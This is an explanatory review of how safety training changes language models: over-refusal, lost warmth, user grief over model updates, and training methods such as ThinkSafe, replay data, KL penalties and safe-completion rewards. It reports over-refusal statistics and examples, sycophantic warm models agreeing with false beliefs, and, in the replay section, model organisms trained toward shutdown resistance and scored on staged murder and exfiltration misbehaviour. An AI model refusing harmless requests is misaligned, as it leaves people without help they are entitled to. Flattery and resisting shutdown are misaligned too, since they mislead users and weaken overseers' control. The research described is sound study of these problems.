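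Ordinary requests were affected too, though less visibly. Lu and colleagues tracked how the smallest model responded when asked to describe how a hurricane forms. In the early and middle stages of training, the total probability of a set of standard refusals reached about 10%. A test that takes only the model's most probable reply could have missed this change, because the model might still have answered nearly every time.

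Lu and colleagues explain the spread of refusals by the similarity between prompts, which they calculate from how the model's outputs for each prompt depend on its weights. Training on one prompt changes the response to another roughly in proportion to their similarity. The similarity between dangerous and merely alarming prompts was high and stayed high throughout training, so the model learned to refuse without learning to tell the two apart.

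This doesn't explain why refusals persist when the training data include alarming but harmless requests with helpful answers. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, offer a reason. Refusals are repetitive, so the harmful examples all push the weights in much the same direction and their effects add up. Call this shared direction g_harm. For a harmless request that sounds alarming, let g_refuse be the direction that makes a refusal more probable and g_help the direction that makes a helpful answer more probable. A step of size η along g_harm changes the log odds of refusing by approximately

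η × (g_refuse · g_harm − g_help · g_harm).

The dot is the same weight-by-weight product that Sun and colleagues use for conflicts between safety and reasoning. Suppose the first product is 0.6, the second is 0.2 and the step size is 0.1. Each step then adds 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.04 to the log odds of refusing. If nothing counteracted this, 50 steps would add 2, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. A refusal that was one-fiftieth as probable as the helpful answer would become about one-seventh as probable.

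Chen and colleagues found that, in Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful examples aligned more closely with refusing alarming but harmless requests than with answering them. This is a tendency, and enough examples of answering such requests can outweigh it. The team trained three older chat models on 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 alarming but harmless requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat then answered 66.0% of the harmless requests in a hard test, OR-Bench-Hard, up from 26.5%. Its safety score on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, stayed at 96%. Results for Gemma-7B-it were mixed. Its safety score rose from 90% to 96%, and it answered more of the harmless requests in one test (80.9%, up from 69.8%) but fewer in OR-Bench-Hard (58.1%, down from 62.3%).

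The wording of the training examples also matters. A typical safe reply contains a refusal statement, such as "I can't help with that", and a rationale. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the two and finds that the refusal statement contributes significantly to false refusals. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that a model learns to refuse in response to cues in the harmful requests it is trained on, and that some of these cues are harmless. For instance, if many of those requests began "My friend told me", that phrase alone could start to trigger refusals.

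Safety and over-refusal need not rise together. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03). On OR-Bench, the models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests.

| Model | Refuses harmless requests | Complies with harmful requests |
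|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both safety and answering harmless requests, and Airavata-7B did badly on both. Because these are different models and not two versions of the same one, developers can't use the comparison to predict what a model will lose in an update. Qwen's results do show that a model can be safe on this test without refusing many harmless requests.

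In one example that comes close to emotional conversation, a user wrote that Judaism was their heritage, that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish. Llama-3-8B replied that it could not provide a response that might seem discriminatory. The user had asked for nothing, and a friend would have said something kind. Grieving or frightened people may run into the same problem, since they often write about death, drugs and violence. But over-refusal tests consist mostly of single requests chosen because they sound dangerous, so a 20% refusal rate on such a test doesn't mean that a fifth of ordinary or emotional conversations would go wrong.

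### Can warmth and reliability be trained separately?

A model can become colder after safety training even if it still answers every question. A developer's ability to prevent this depends partly on whether warmth can change independently of the behaviour the training is meant to improve.

The most careful experiment on this, reported in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), tested the reverse effect by making five models warmer and measuring how their accuracy changed. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then used SFT to train GPT-4o itself and four open models with 8 to 70 billion weights. Human raters confirmed that the new versions came across as warmer.

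The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.4 points, from error rates that had ranged between 4% and 35%. (The range of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract is larger than any of these averages, and presumably refers to particular models and conditions.)

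Mistakes became more common when the user seemed vulnerable. The gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when a message expressed sadness, but shrank to 5.2 when it expressed deference to the model. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", and 12.1 when they also expressed emotion. In an example from the study, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

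Further tests ruled out several other explanations:

- General damage from training is unlikely. The warm models did about as well as the originals on school mathematics and broad knowledge, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the latter. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- Shorter replies account for little of the effect. The warm models wrote 734 characters on average and the originals 877, but after adjusting for length the rise in errors was still 7.0 points.
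- Training on the same conversations in a cold style did not have the same effect. Ibrahim and colleagues did this with three of the models, and the change in error rate ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13.
- Asking for warmth in the system prompt, with no training at all, also tended to reduce accuracy, though by less and not as consistently.

The cold models are the strongest evidence that warmth itself was responsible, because they were trained with the same method on the same conversations as the warm models. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the warm and cold replies may also have differed in ways other than warmth. They conclude that warmth and accuracy may not be independent "by default". They did not test whether better training could separate the two, for example by using replies from skilled therapists who disagree kindly.

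Ibrahim and colleagues changed warmth and measured accuracy, so their result doesn't show that safety training makes models cold. Testing that would require changing only the safety behaviour and measuring warmth, and OpenAI published no such measurement for its October 2025 update. The cold models' accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so a developer who tested only accuracy would have no sign that the models had lost warmth.

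The study's warm models did worst when a distressed user held a false belief. The October update was meant to handle similar cases, such as that of the person who thinks aircraft are stealing their thoughts. OpenAI's sample reply is kind and also contradicts the belief. If the model does this reliably, warmth and accuracy can go together, at least in a narrow area where clinicians have written the examples. We can't tell from the published scores whether it does, because they measure only whether the reply was "not unsafe".

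### How users reacted when a model changed

Companies rarely test whether people feel worse after an update, but users often say they do. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which a team led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two chatbot changes. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% after Replika, an AI companion app, changed in February 2023, and from 20% to 33% after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common, and some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

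Replika's change removed a feature for safety reasons. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that Italy's data protection authority had cited reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika then removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, and companions that used to join in answered "let's change the subject". In March the company restored the feature for people who had signed up before February. ChatGPT's change, by contrast, replaced the whole model, so users lost GPT-4o's tone, habits and any work tasks it did better, all at once. Neither case isolates the effect of safety training, and neither is the October update.

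The people who post are also not typical users. De Freitas says they are more likely to be heavy users and may have fewer friends offline, though he expects the average person to react in the same way, but less strongly. Among the posts about losing an attachment, about 20% of those on Replika and 15% of those on ChatGPT mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These posts are worrying, but they aren't diagnoses, and we can't tell from the study how many people became ill.

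A smaller study, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), suggests that not all the anger over GPT-4o was about attachment. It examined 1,482 #Keep4o posts from only 381 accounts over nine days. About 27% expressed a personal bond with the model and 13% described depending on it for work. Others objected to having no choice. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*, about half of the posts that used words like "forced" demanded rights of some kind, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. Expressions of grief were about equally common in both groups. Giving users a choice of model might therefore have calmed some of the protest without making the new model warmer.

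Many of these users said that the newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by running 14 scripted conversations, five times each, with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An automated grader scored the 2,100 replies out of 10.

| | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
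| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance, but the differences in recognising crises and avoiding harmful advice were not. The result that Keeman and Keeman consider most critical for safety comes from a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm. GPT-4o scored an average of 3.6 for recognising the crisis in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. GPT-5-mini was also more willing to give advice, and sometimes gave too much. With a user who had panic attacks, it scored 7.64 for avoiding harmful advice, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o.

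These results make it less likely that safer models must be less empathetic, but they don't show that users imagined the change. GPT-5-mini is a smaller model than the one that became ChatGPT's default. The system prompt told every model to be warm, which could have hidden a difference in how they behave without that instruction. The grader belongs to a company that the first author founded, and nobody had checked its scores against human clinicians' scores. Every model averaged nearly 9 for empathy, so its scores may also be too high to reveal what users noticed. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which sorts the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o, includes complaints that the newer model missed context and felt rigid. A model could have these faults and still write sentences that a grader counts as empathetic.

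### Is less attachment a loss or the purpose?

OpenAI had reasons for wanting some users to be less attached. In August 2025, the company admitted that ChatGPT had been too agreeable and had failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency (Psychiatric Times, 2025). Under its October taxonomy, attachment is a problem only when it harms the rest of a person's life. By that standard, the change succeeds if a user returns to their friends because ChatGPT has become less absorbing, even if they miss the old version.

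Some research supports the concern. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study in which Replika users' Reddit posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. The university calls the evidence causal, but interviewees often said they had turned to a companion during a period of loneliness or grief, so it is hard to separate the app's effect from the troubles that led people to it.

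Altman said some users had told him that the older ChatGPT was the first source of support they had ever had and had helped them make changes in their lives. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says users need ChatGPT to be a yes man* quotes him relaying the view that it may have been bad for other people's mental health but "was great for my mental health". Such users may be right about themselves, but they can't know how the same behaviour affected other people, and a company that trains one default model for everyone has to consider both groups.

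De Freitas takes a position between the two. "Attachment to an AI is not problematic per se," he told Boles, because it can give people a sense of security that makes them more resilient. But he warns that the company can then hurt them by changing the product. On this view, the developer is partly responsible, since the harm comes from the update as well as the attachment. The earlier paper on Replika found that active users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, so even a justified safety update may be painful for them.

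Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, accept that some relationships with AI companions should end and ask how to end them with less harm. They read posts from five Reddit forums about AI relationships and found that people who ended the relationship themselves felt more closure. Those who believed a change to their companion was reversible often kept trying to get the old one back. The researchers recommend that companies plan for an ending and use it to steer people towards human relationships.

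The disagreement is partly about facts that nobody has established. OpenAI's case would be much stronger if users who lost GPT-4o went on to see more of their friends and felt better after six months, while the users' case would be much stronger if they became lonelier. Posts written in the weeks around a change are too early to show which happened.

The disagreement also comes partly from confusing users' attachment to the model with the support it gives them. OpenAI does not argue that ChatGPT should give less support. Altman's October post promised to relax the restrictions in most cases, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*. When the company retired GPT-4o in February 2026, it said it had built the model's warmth into newer ones. Four people with AI companions told Semafor, for *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal*,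 that the newer models don't communicate in the same way. Both sides therefore treat warmth as worth keeping, but they disagree about whether OpenAI has kept it.

A developer can use this distinction to decide what to protect. Suppose a user writes, "You're the only one I can talk to about the divorce." The reference version responds with sympathy and asks how they are coping. An update could reasonably add a question about whether a sister or an old friend might want to hear from them. But if the updated model suggests the sister and drops the sympathy and the question about coping, the user has lost emotional support. The developer should count this as a regression even if the user becomes less attached to the model.

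Some cases are harder to judge. Semafor describes a woman who considers herself married to a ChatGPT companion and is working with a human therapist to cut her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight. A reply that comforts her in the moment could make it harder for her to cut back. OpenAI's own clinicians often disagreed about which replies were desirable.

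## Which training data and rewards do the least damage?

Safety training tends to do the least damage when a model learns from safe answers in its own words, and when the developer mixes in some of the model's own ordinary answers. RL also trains on the model's own writing, which is probably the main reason it causes less forgetting. Nearly all of this evidence concerns mathematics, science and code, and none of the experiments below measured emotional support.

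### Why another model's answers change more

Suppose someone asks a model how to make a nerve agent, and the first token of the reply determines the rest. The reference version begins with "Sure" 60% of the time and then complies. The other 40% of the time, it begins with one of three other tokens, all of which lead to safe replies. The developer can train the model on its own safe replies or on another model's, which always begin with "Unfortunately".

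| First token | Reference version | Trained on its own safe replies | Trained on the other model's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| "Sorry" | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0 |
| "This" | 0.09 | 0.225 | 0 |
| "Unfortunately" | 0.01 | 0.025 | 1 |
| KL divergence from reference | 0 | 0.92 | 4.61 |

Both new versions are completely safe, but the second has moved five times as far from the old model. Any safe version must drop "Sure". Since 40% of the old replies were safe, this moves the model by at least −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. Lee and colleagues prove that the smallest change that works keeps the safe replies in their old proportions. The second version's other 3.69 comes from also dropping "Sorry" and "This", which were already safe.

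The same applies to later tokens. Lee and colleagues' perplexity figures imply that Qwen3-1.7B gave a typical token a probability of about 65% in safety data it had written itself, compared with 14% in STAR-1, which a larger model wrote. Training on STAR-1 therefore has much more to change.

The change spreads because the model uses the same weights to write refusals, proofs and letters. A reasoning model may write "wait" or "let me check" in many kinds of answers. If the borrowed refusals never contain such phrases, training on those refusals may make the phrases rarer in mathematics too.

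### Letting the model write its own safe answers

Data that the model would itself be likely to produce are called on-distribution data. The obvious difficulty is that a model in need of safety training often writes unsafe answers. ThinkSafe, the method of Lee and colleagues, gets round this by telling the model to refuse:

1. The developer freezes a copy of the model and collects harmful and harmless prompts.
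2. Before each harmful prompt, the developer adds an instruction such as "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The frozen copy then writes a chain of thought and a refusal.
3. The copy answers the harmless prompts directly, with no added instruction.
4. A safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, checks every response, and the developer discards any that it marks as unsafe.
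5. The developer removes the added instruction and uses SFT to train the model on the remaining prompts and responses.

The instruction in the second step makes a large difference. For comparison, Lee and colleagues sampled five replies to each prompt without the instruction and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A request that the model refuses 40% of the time passes this filter about 1% of the time (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01), so the data consist mostly of requests that the model already handles well. Training on these data did not make Qwen3-8B safer.

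The next table compares ThinkSafe with STAR-1. The failure rate averages the share of harmful answers on three benchmarks and the share of refusals on a set of harmless requests. All models were trained with low-rank adapters (LoRA).

| Model | Failures before | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe | Reasoning before | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 | 41.9 | 29.7 | 45.0 | 41.7 | 44.0 |
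| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.3 | 25.6 | 17.4 | 64.9 | 65.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 | 15.4 | 4.5 | 76.1 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 50.2 | 47.7 | 42.2 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 57.3 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 39.1 | 13.6 | 19.1 | 67.7 | 64.5 | 67.6 |

Across the seven models tested, ThinkSafe never lowered the average reasoning score by more than a point, and it had the lowest failure rate on six of them. On R1-Distill-8B, STAR-1 made the model safer but lowered its reasoning score by three points.

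ThinkSafe relies on the model's existing ability to recognise harm and can't add missing knowledge. After training, R1-Distill-1.5B still gave harmful answers to 53% of the questions in HarmBench. The tests used single prompts, so they provide little evidence of whether the model would keep refusing over a long conversation.

Some developers already have answers they want to use, such as replies written by clinicians. They can adapt these to the model with distribution-grounded refinement, the method behind Xie and colleagues' rewriting experiment. They ask the model to rewrite each chain of thought in its own words, then each final answer. If the model writes more than 5,000 tokens, or comments on the task instead of rewriting the text, they keep the original. They then train the model on the resulting data with ordinary SFT.

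| Model and safety data | Reasoning before | Original answers | Rewritten answers | Safe replies, original | Safe replies, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| s1.1-7B, STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| s1.1-7B, R1-ACT | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 | 97.0 | 93.9 |

Rewriting recovered much of the loss on two of the datasets, but every model still scored at least eight points lower on reasoning than before. These runs trained all the weights at a high learning rate. When Xie and colleagues trained a compressed 7-billion-weight model through adapters, 98.7% of its replies were safe and its reasoning score rose slightly, from 57.8 to 59.2. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to rewriting, because the same adapter training on the original answers left all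 three safety scores exactly unchanged, as if the training had had no effect. Xie and colleagues trained on four RTX Pro 6000 processors but give no training times.

Training a model on its own words may also teach the new behaviour less strongly. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), de la Fuente and Conmy taught Qwen3.5-4B two test behaviours, concern for animals and resistance to being shut down. GPT-4.1 wrote the first drafts of the training data, which different models then rewrote. The student scored 73% to 74% on GPQA, the doctoral-level science test, before training. It scored 67% to 69% after training on its own rewrites, and 57% to 60% after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Anthropic's Sonnet 5. A larger Qwen model's rewrites did as little damage as the student's own, so a closely related model may be a good enough source. But the student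 showed both behaviours more strongly when GPT-4.1 had done the rewriting. Xie and colleagues may have seen the same effect. With rewritten data, s1.1-32B gave safe replies to 82.0% of the prompts in WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, compared with 91.6% with the original data.

### Suppressed abilities that a little training restores

If training on another model's answers damages reasoning by changing how a model writes, the model may still have the underlying ability. Prasanna, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, tested this without any safety data. They trained several models on other models' replies to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary chat requests, then gave them 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Scores for following instructions and for multiple-choice knowledge mostly held up, but scores on school and olympiad mathematics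 fell sharply in some of the models.

Prasanna and colleagues then trained the damaged models on a small number of chat replies that the same models had written before the damage. In most cases this quickly restored the mathematics scores. Chat replies can't teach olympiad mathematics, so the models must have kept the ability but stopped using it properly. The researchers think that training on replies from other models had pushed the models into a style of reasoning that they were bad at. Qwen models, for example, normally set out their working with headings and mathematical notation, but stopped doing so after training on replies from a small Llama model.

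Several other results fit this explanation:

- When the researchers started a damaged Qwen model's answer with text from the undamaged version, its performance improved.
- They trained models on two kinds of example, each with its own label in the system prompt. Mathematics suffered under one label and not under the other. General damage to the weights would have lowered the scores under both.
- Training reasoning models only on final answers, so that their chains of thought stayed as they were, did less harm.

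The evidence for suppression is weaker for Llama-70B, one of the larger models. When the researchers trained all the weights, the Qwen models recovered completely but Llama-70B did not, so it may have permanently lost some ability. Even with 64 attempts at each olympiad problem, a damaged Qwen model still did slightly worse than the original.

In these experiments, the perplexity of the borrowed text was only weakly related to the damage, which complicates the account of token probabilities given above. Lists of three-digit numbers from another model had higher perplexity than that model's chat replies but did much less harm. The same was true of replies that a model wrote itself after being told to talk like a pirate. The damage seems to depend less on how surprising the training text is than on whether it changes how the model works through a problem.

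### Replay data

A developer could repair a suppressed ability after the safety training, but the repair may undo the safety improvements. Preventing the damage is better, and a developer can do this by mixing examples of ordinary tasks, called replay data, into the safety training. Whenever a safety example has made the ordinary answer to one of these tasks less probable, training on the replay example pushes its probability back up.

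De la Fuente and Conmy tested this on Qwen3-32B. Their safety data were 9,963 answers that Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, wrote from a philosophical outlook that stresses impermanence. They meant the outlook to reduce self-interested misbehaviour, which they measured in staged scenarios about murder and exfiltration (secretly moving data out of a system). For replay, they used 2,956 of Qwen3-32B's own answers to everyday instructions, which made up about 23% of the mixture.

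| Training | GPQA (%) | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 40–46 |
| Claude's answers only | 48 | 2–3 |
| Qwen's own ordinary answers mixed in from the start | 69 | 4 |
| Qwen's own ordinary answers added afterwards | 71 | 41 |
| Sonnet's ordinary answers mixed in from the start | 39 | 1 |

The mixture kept both the science score and the new behaviour. Adding the same kind of data afterwards restored the science score but returned misbehaviour to about its old level. The last row, from a single run, suggests that ordinary tasks aren't enough on their own. That run used the same prompts as the successful mixture and differed only in the source of the answers.

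Part of the loss on GPQA came from unfinished answers. A version of the model with all its weights trained gave a readable final answer to 71% of the questions, compared with about 98% before training and 96% with replay. It also did worse on the questions it finished.

The abilities that replay protects depend on the data it contains. Everyday instructions protected GPQA scores even though they weren't science questions, presumably because the model works through both in a similar way. A mixture of mathematics and code would be a poor choice for protecting supportive conversation. If safety training makes the model send every grieving user to a hotline, that change won't make the proofs and programs in the mixture less probable, so training on them won't correct it. Mathematics scores may also stay the same, leaving the developer with no warning of the problem.

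Even replaying everyday instructions might not protect the conversations most similar to those the update targets. De la Fuente and Conmy note that replay could preserve reasoning on general prompts but leave it worse on prompts that resemble the new behaviour, though they didn't test this. For an update about suicidal users, the most similar conversations are with people who are bereaved, lonely or exhausted. The replay data could therefore include the reference version's replies to such people. Someone would need to read those replies first, because replay also preserves faults the update may be meant to remove, such as encouraging a delusion.

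### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

RL avoids borrowed answers altogether, because the model writes a response and then learns from its score. The usual objective, as *Retaining by Doing* gives it, is to choose the weights θ that maximise

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

- x is a prompt, and y is a response that the current model writes to it.
- r(x, y) is the reward, for instance 1 for a safe reply and 0 for an unsafe one.
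- E means the average over prompts and responses.
- π_θ gives the current model's probabilities, and π_ref those of the model before training.
- β sets how heavily the objective penalises the KL divergence between the two.

In the nerve-agent example, the reference version scores 0.40, since 40% of its replies are safe and it incurs no penalty. With β = 0.05, a model that refuses in its old style scores 1 − 0.05 × 0.92, or about 0.95. One that always begins with "Unfortunately" is just as safe but scores only 0.77. Too strong a penalty prevents the update from working. With β = 1, the version with the highest possible score would still comply 36% of the time.

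RL seems to stay close to the original model even without the penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, using dozens of settings for SFT and RL and no KL penalty. At the same level of success on the new task, RL left scores on older tasks almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them. Of the many ways to do a new task well, RL tends to find one close to the original model, a tendency they call "RL's Razor". This happens because RL can reinforce only the responses that the model writes. In the example, the model would write "Unfortunately" about once in a hundred attempts, so RL would mostly strengthen "Sorry".

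Shenfeld and colleagues also found that a model's KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicts how much it forgets. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in language models. To test whether this divergence causes forgetting, they worked out which correct labels would move the image network least and trained it on those with SFT. It forgot less than it did under RL. This is good evidence that the outputs a model is trained on matter more than whether the method is SFT or RL, although an image network is much simpler than a chatbot.

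*Retaining by Doing* similarly found that removing the KL penalty made little difference to forgetting in most of its comparisons, except when Llama models were learning to follow instructions. Some developers seem to manage without the penalty. In lecture slides, Lambert says that leaving it out without comment is now the default for leading models, citing the report on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, as an example.

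The two lines of research disagree about how fresh the model's own data must be. In *Retaining by Doing*, SFT on answers that the initial model wrote once, before training, still caused considerable forgetting. Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially. ThinkSafe's data also come from the initial model, yet they did little damage. One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the default in *Retaining by Doing*, where the lower rate also reduced forgetting but taught the new task less well. Refusing may be easier to teach than a new skill. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to raise s1.1-7B's average safety score from 38.3 to between 88.4 and 98.2. (Such a small dataset isn't a gentle option, because the resulting models answered only 30% to 52% of harmless requests that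 sound dangerous.)

Careful tuning can also narrow the gap between SFT and RL. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2026) reports that a lower learning rate greatly reduces the loss of general abilities with little loss of performance on the new task, though none of the methods it tested removed the trade-off completely. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that SFT causes far less forgetting than people think, and that the forgetting often comes from choosing the settings that do best on the new task. It recommends also checking each candidate on a small sample of older abilities. For a safety-only update, the safest candidate may therefore be the wrong one to keep.

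Lee and colleagues caution that the KL divergence between the training data and the original model doesn't determine performance on its own. Their comparison of methods on Qwen3-0.6B, including the RL method GRPO, shows that many other things matter. In on-policy self-distillation, the model writes responses, and a frozen copy instructed to refuse harmful prompts corrects them token by token.

| Method | Hours | Failures (%) | Reasoning (%) |
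|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.2 | 45.0 |
| ThinkSafe | 3.05 | 29.7 | 44.0 |
| ThinkSafe with KL term | 3.45 | 26.4 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 21.3 | 37.0 | 45.7 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 37.2 | 28.9 | 45.7 |

ThinkSafe took about a seventh as long as GRPO, including the time spent writing its data. The version with the KL term applies it only to harmless prompts, where it trains the model to match the frozen copy's probabilities for every possible next token. Adding the term improved both scores and took 24 more minutes. It also comes close to the aim of a safety-only update, because it discourages change on ordinary requests and leaves the model free to change on dangerous ones. But these results come from one very small model, and a difference of a point or two in reasoning could easily be noise.

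### Rewarding more than one thing

RL trains a model towards whatever the reward measures. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is safe, a blunt refusal gets the maximum reward, and so does a safe answer that follows a chain of thought full of dangerous detail. SAVeR², a three-stage method from Sun and colleagues, instead scores several qualities separately.

The first stage is a short warm-up with SFT. A stronger reasoning model answers 100 prompts, each time assessing the request, explaining why it is harmful, refusing, and suggesting a safe alternative. In the second stage, the developer chooses training prompts by difficulty. The warmed-up model answers each prompt several times, and the prompt's difficulty is one minus the average reward. The developer drops the easiest prompts, from which the model has little left to learn, and draws mostly from those near a target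 difficulty that depends on the model's size.

The third stage is GRPO on a mixture of harmful, harmless and reasoning prompts. For a harmful prompt, the reward is

R = R_reasoning + R_harmless + R_consistent + R_useful.

For harmful prompts, the four parts of the reward favour responses that reason about whether the request is safe, contain no harmful content anywhere, give an answer that agrees with the reasoning, and offer constructive advice alongside the refusal. Each part can have its own weight, but Sun and colleagues set them all to 1. GPT-4o scores the responses using guidelines that another model has written for each prompt. For harmless prompts, a matching set of rewards favours recognising that the request is fine and answering it well. A program checks the answers to mathematics problems and runs tests on code.

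Sun and colleagues also correct each safety step that would harm reasoning. When the safety direction g_s conflicts with the reasoning direction g_r, so that g_s · g_r is negative, they replace g_s with

g_s − [(g_s · g_r) / (g_r · g_r)] × g_r.

In the earlier example of a model with two weights, g_s = (2, −3), g_r = (1, 2) and their product is −4. Since g_r · g_r is 5, the corrected direction is (2, −3) + 0.8 × (1, 2) = (2.8, −1.4). Its product with g_r is zero, so a small step in this direction no longer lowers the reasoning score. The correction also makes the step about a quarter less effective for safety (9.8 instead of 13, measured by its product with g_s). To limit this loss, the method favours reasoning examples that conflict least with safety.

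| Model | Safety before | GRPO, one reward | SAVeR² | General tasks before | GRPO, one reward | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 31.0 | 79.2 | 82.7 | 45.9 | 44.2 | 47.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.0 | 78.7 | 92.8 | 65.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 65.8 | 82.1 | 94.3 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 73.8 |

SAVeR² was safer than single-reward GRPO at every model size and did better on general tasks. When Sun and colleagues trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, its score for how well its chain of thought handled danger rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. That run took 500 steps on 1,024 processors, while training the smaller models took at most 160 steps on eight.

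The rewards improve different aspects of safety. Removing the reward for harmless content lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on WildJailbreak from 98.4% to 66.4%. Removing the consistency reward lowered that score only to 93.2%, but it reduced the score for safety in the chain of thought from 78.0 to 47.9. Removing the reasoning data lowered the model's results on mathematics and code without making it safer.

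Training damaged the model's handling of harmless requests more than its reasoning. Before training, the 7-billion-weight model refused 4.7% of the harmless requests in three tests. After SAVeR² training, it refused 47.7% without the harmless prompts and 22.3% with them. A developer who tested only mathematics and code would see almost no damage from the update with harmless prompts, even though the model refused nearly five times as many of these requests as before.

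### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

Over-refusal is partly a result of training a model to judge whether a request is acceptable and then either answer it in full or refuse. OpenAI trained its models this way before GPT-5. The method works badly for dual-use questions, where the same words might come from a student or an attacker, and a general answer is safe but a detailed one isn't. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe-completion training, which bases the reward on the response instead of the request. The model earns reward for being as helpful as it can within the safety policy, and loses reward for violating it.

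A simple version of such a reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. Suppose somebody asks for the exact steps to culture a dangerous bacterium, and the scores are as follows:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General explanation of how laboratories handle it, without the steps | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

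Because the safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for an unsafe reply, and a bare refusal gets a low reward. The same reward would suit the case of the bereaved user who asks whether morphine killed their mother. Explaining how hospitals use the drug is safe and much more helpful than telling the user to ask a doctor.

OpenAI reported that safe-completion training made its models more helpful and safer, especially on dual-use requests, and that their remaining policy violations were less severe. The evidence comes from controlled experiments and a comparison of GPT-5 with the older model o3. The experiments are the better evidence, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in much more than their safety training. OpenAI both designed the method and graded the results.

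Safe-completion training is limited by the quality of the policy and scores it uses. The August version of GPT-5 had this training but passed only 27% of OpenAI's later tests on mental health. After the October update trained it on detailed guidance for such conversations, it passed 92%.

### Supportive conversation has no answer key

A program can check a mathematical answer regardless of how the model reached it, but it can't check a reply to someone who writes, "You're the only one I can talk to about the divorce." Sun and colleagues describe all their rewards as verifiable, but the ones for safety and usefulness are subjective scores from another model. These scores work fairly well for refusals, because a grader can usually detect whether a reply contains instructions for a weapon, but it is much harder to determine whether a reply comforted someone.

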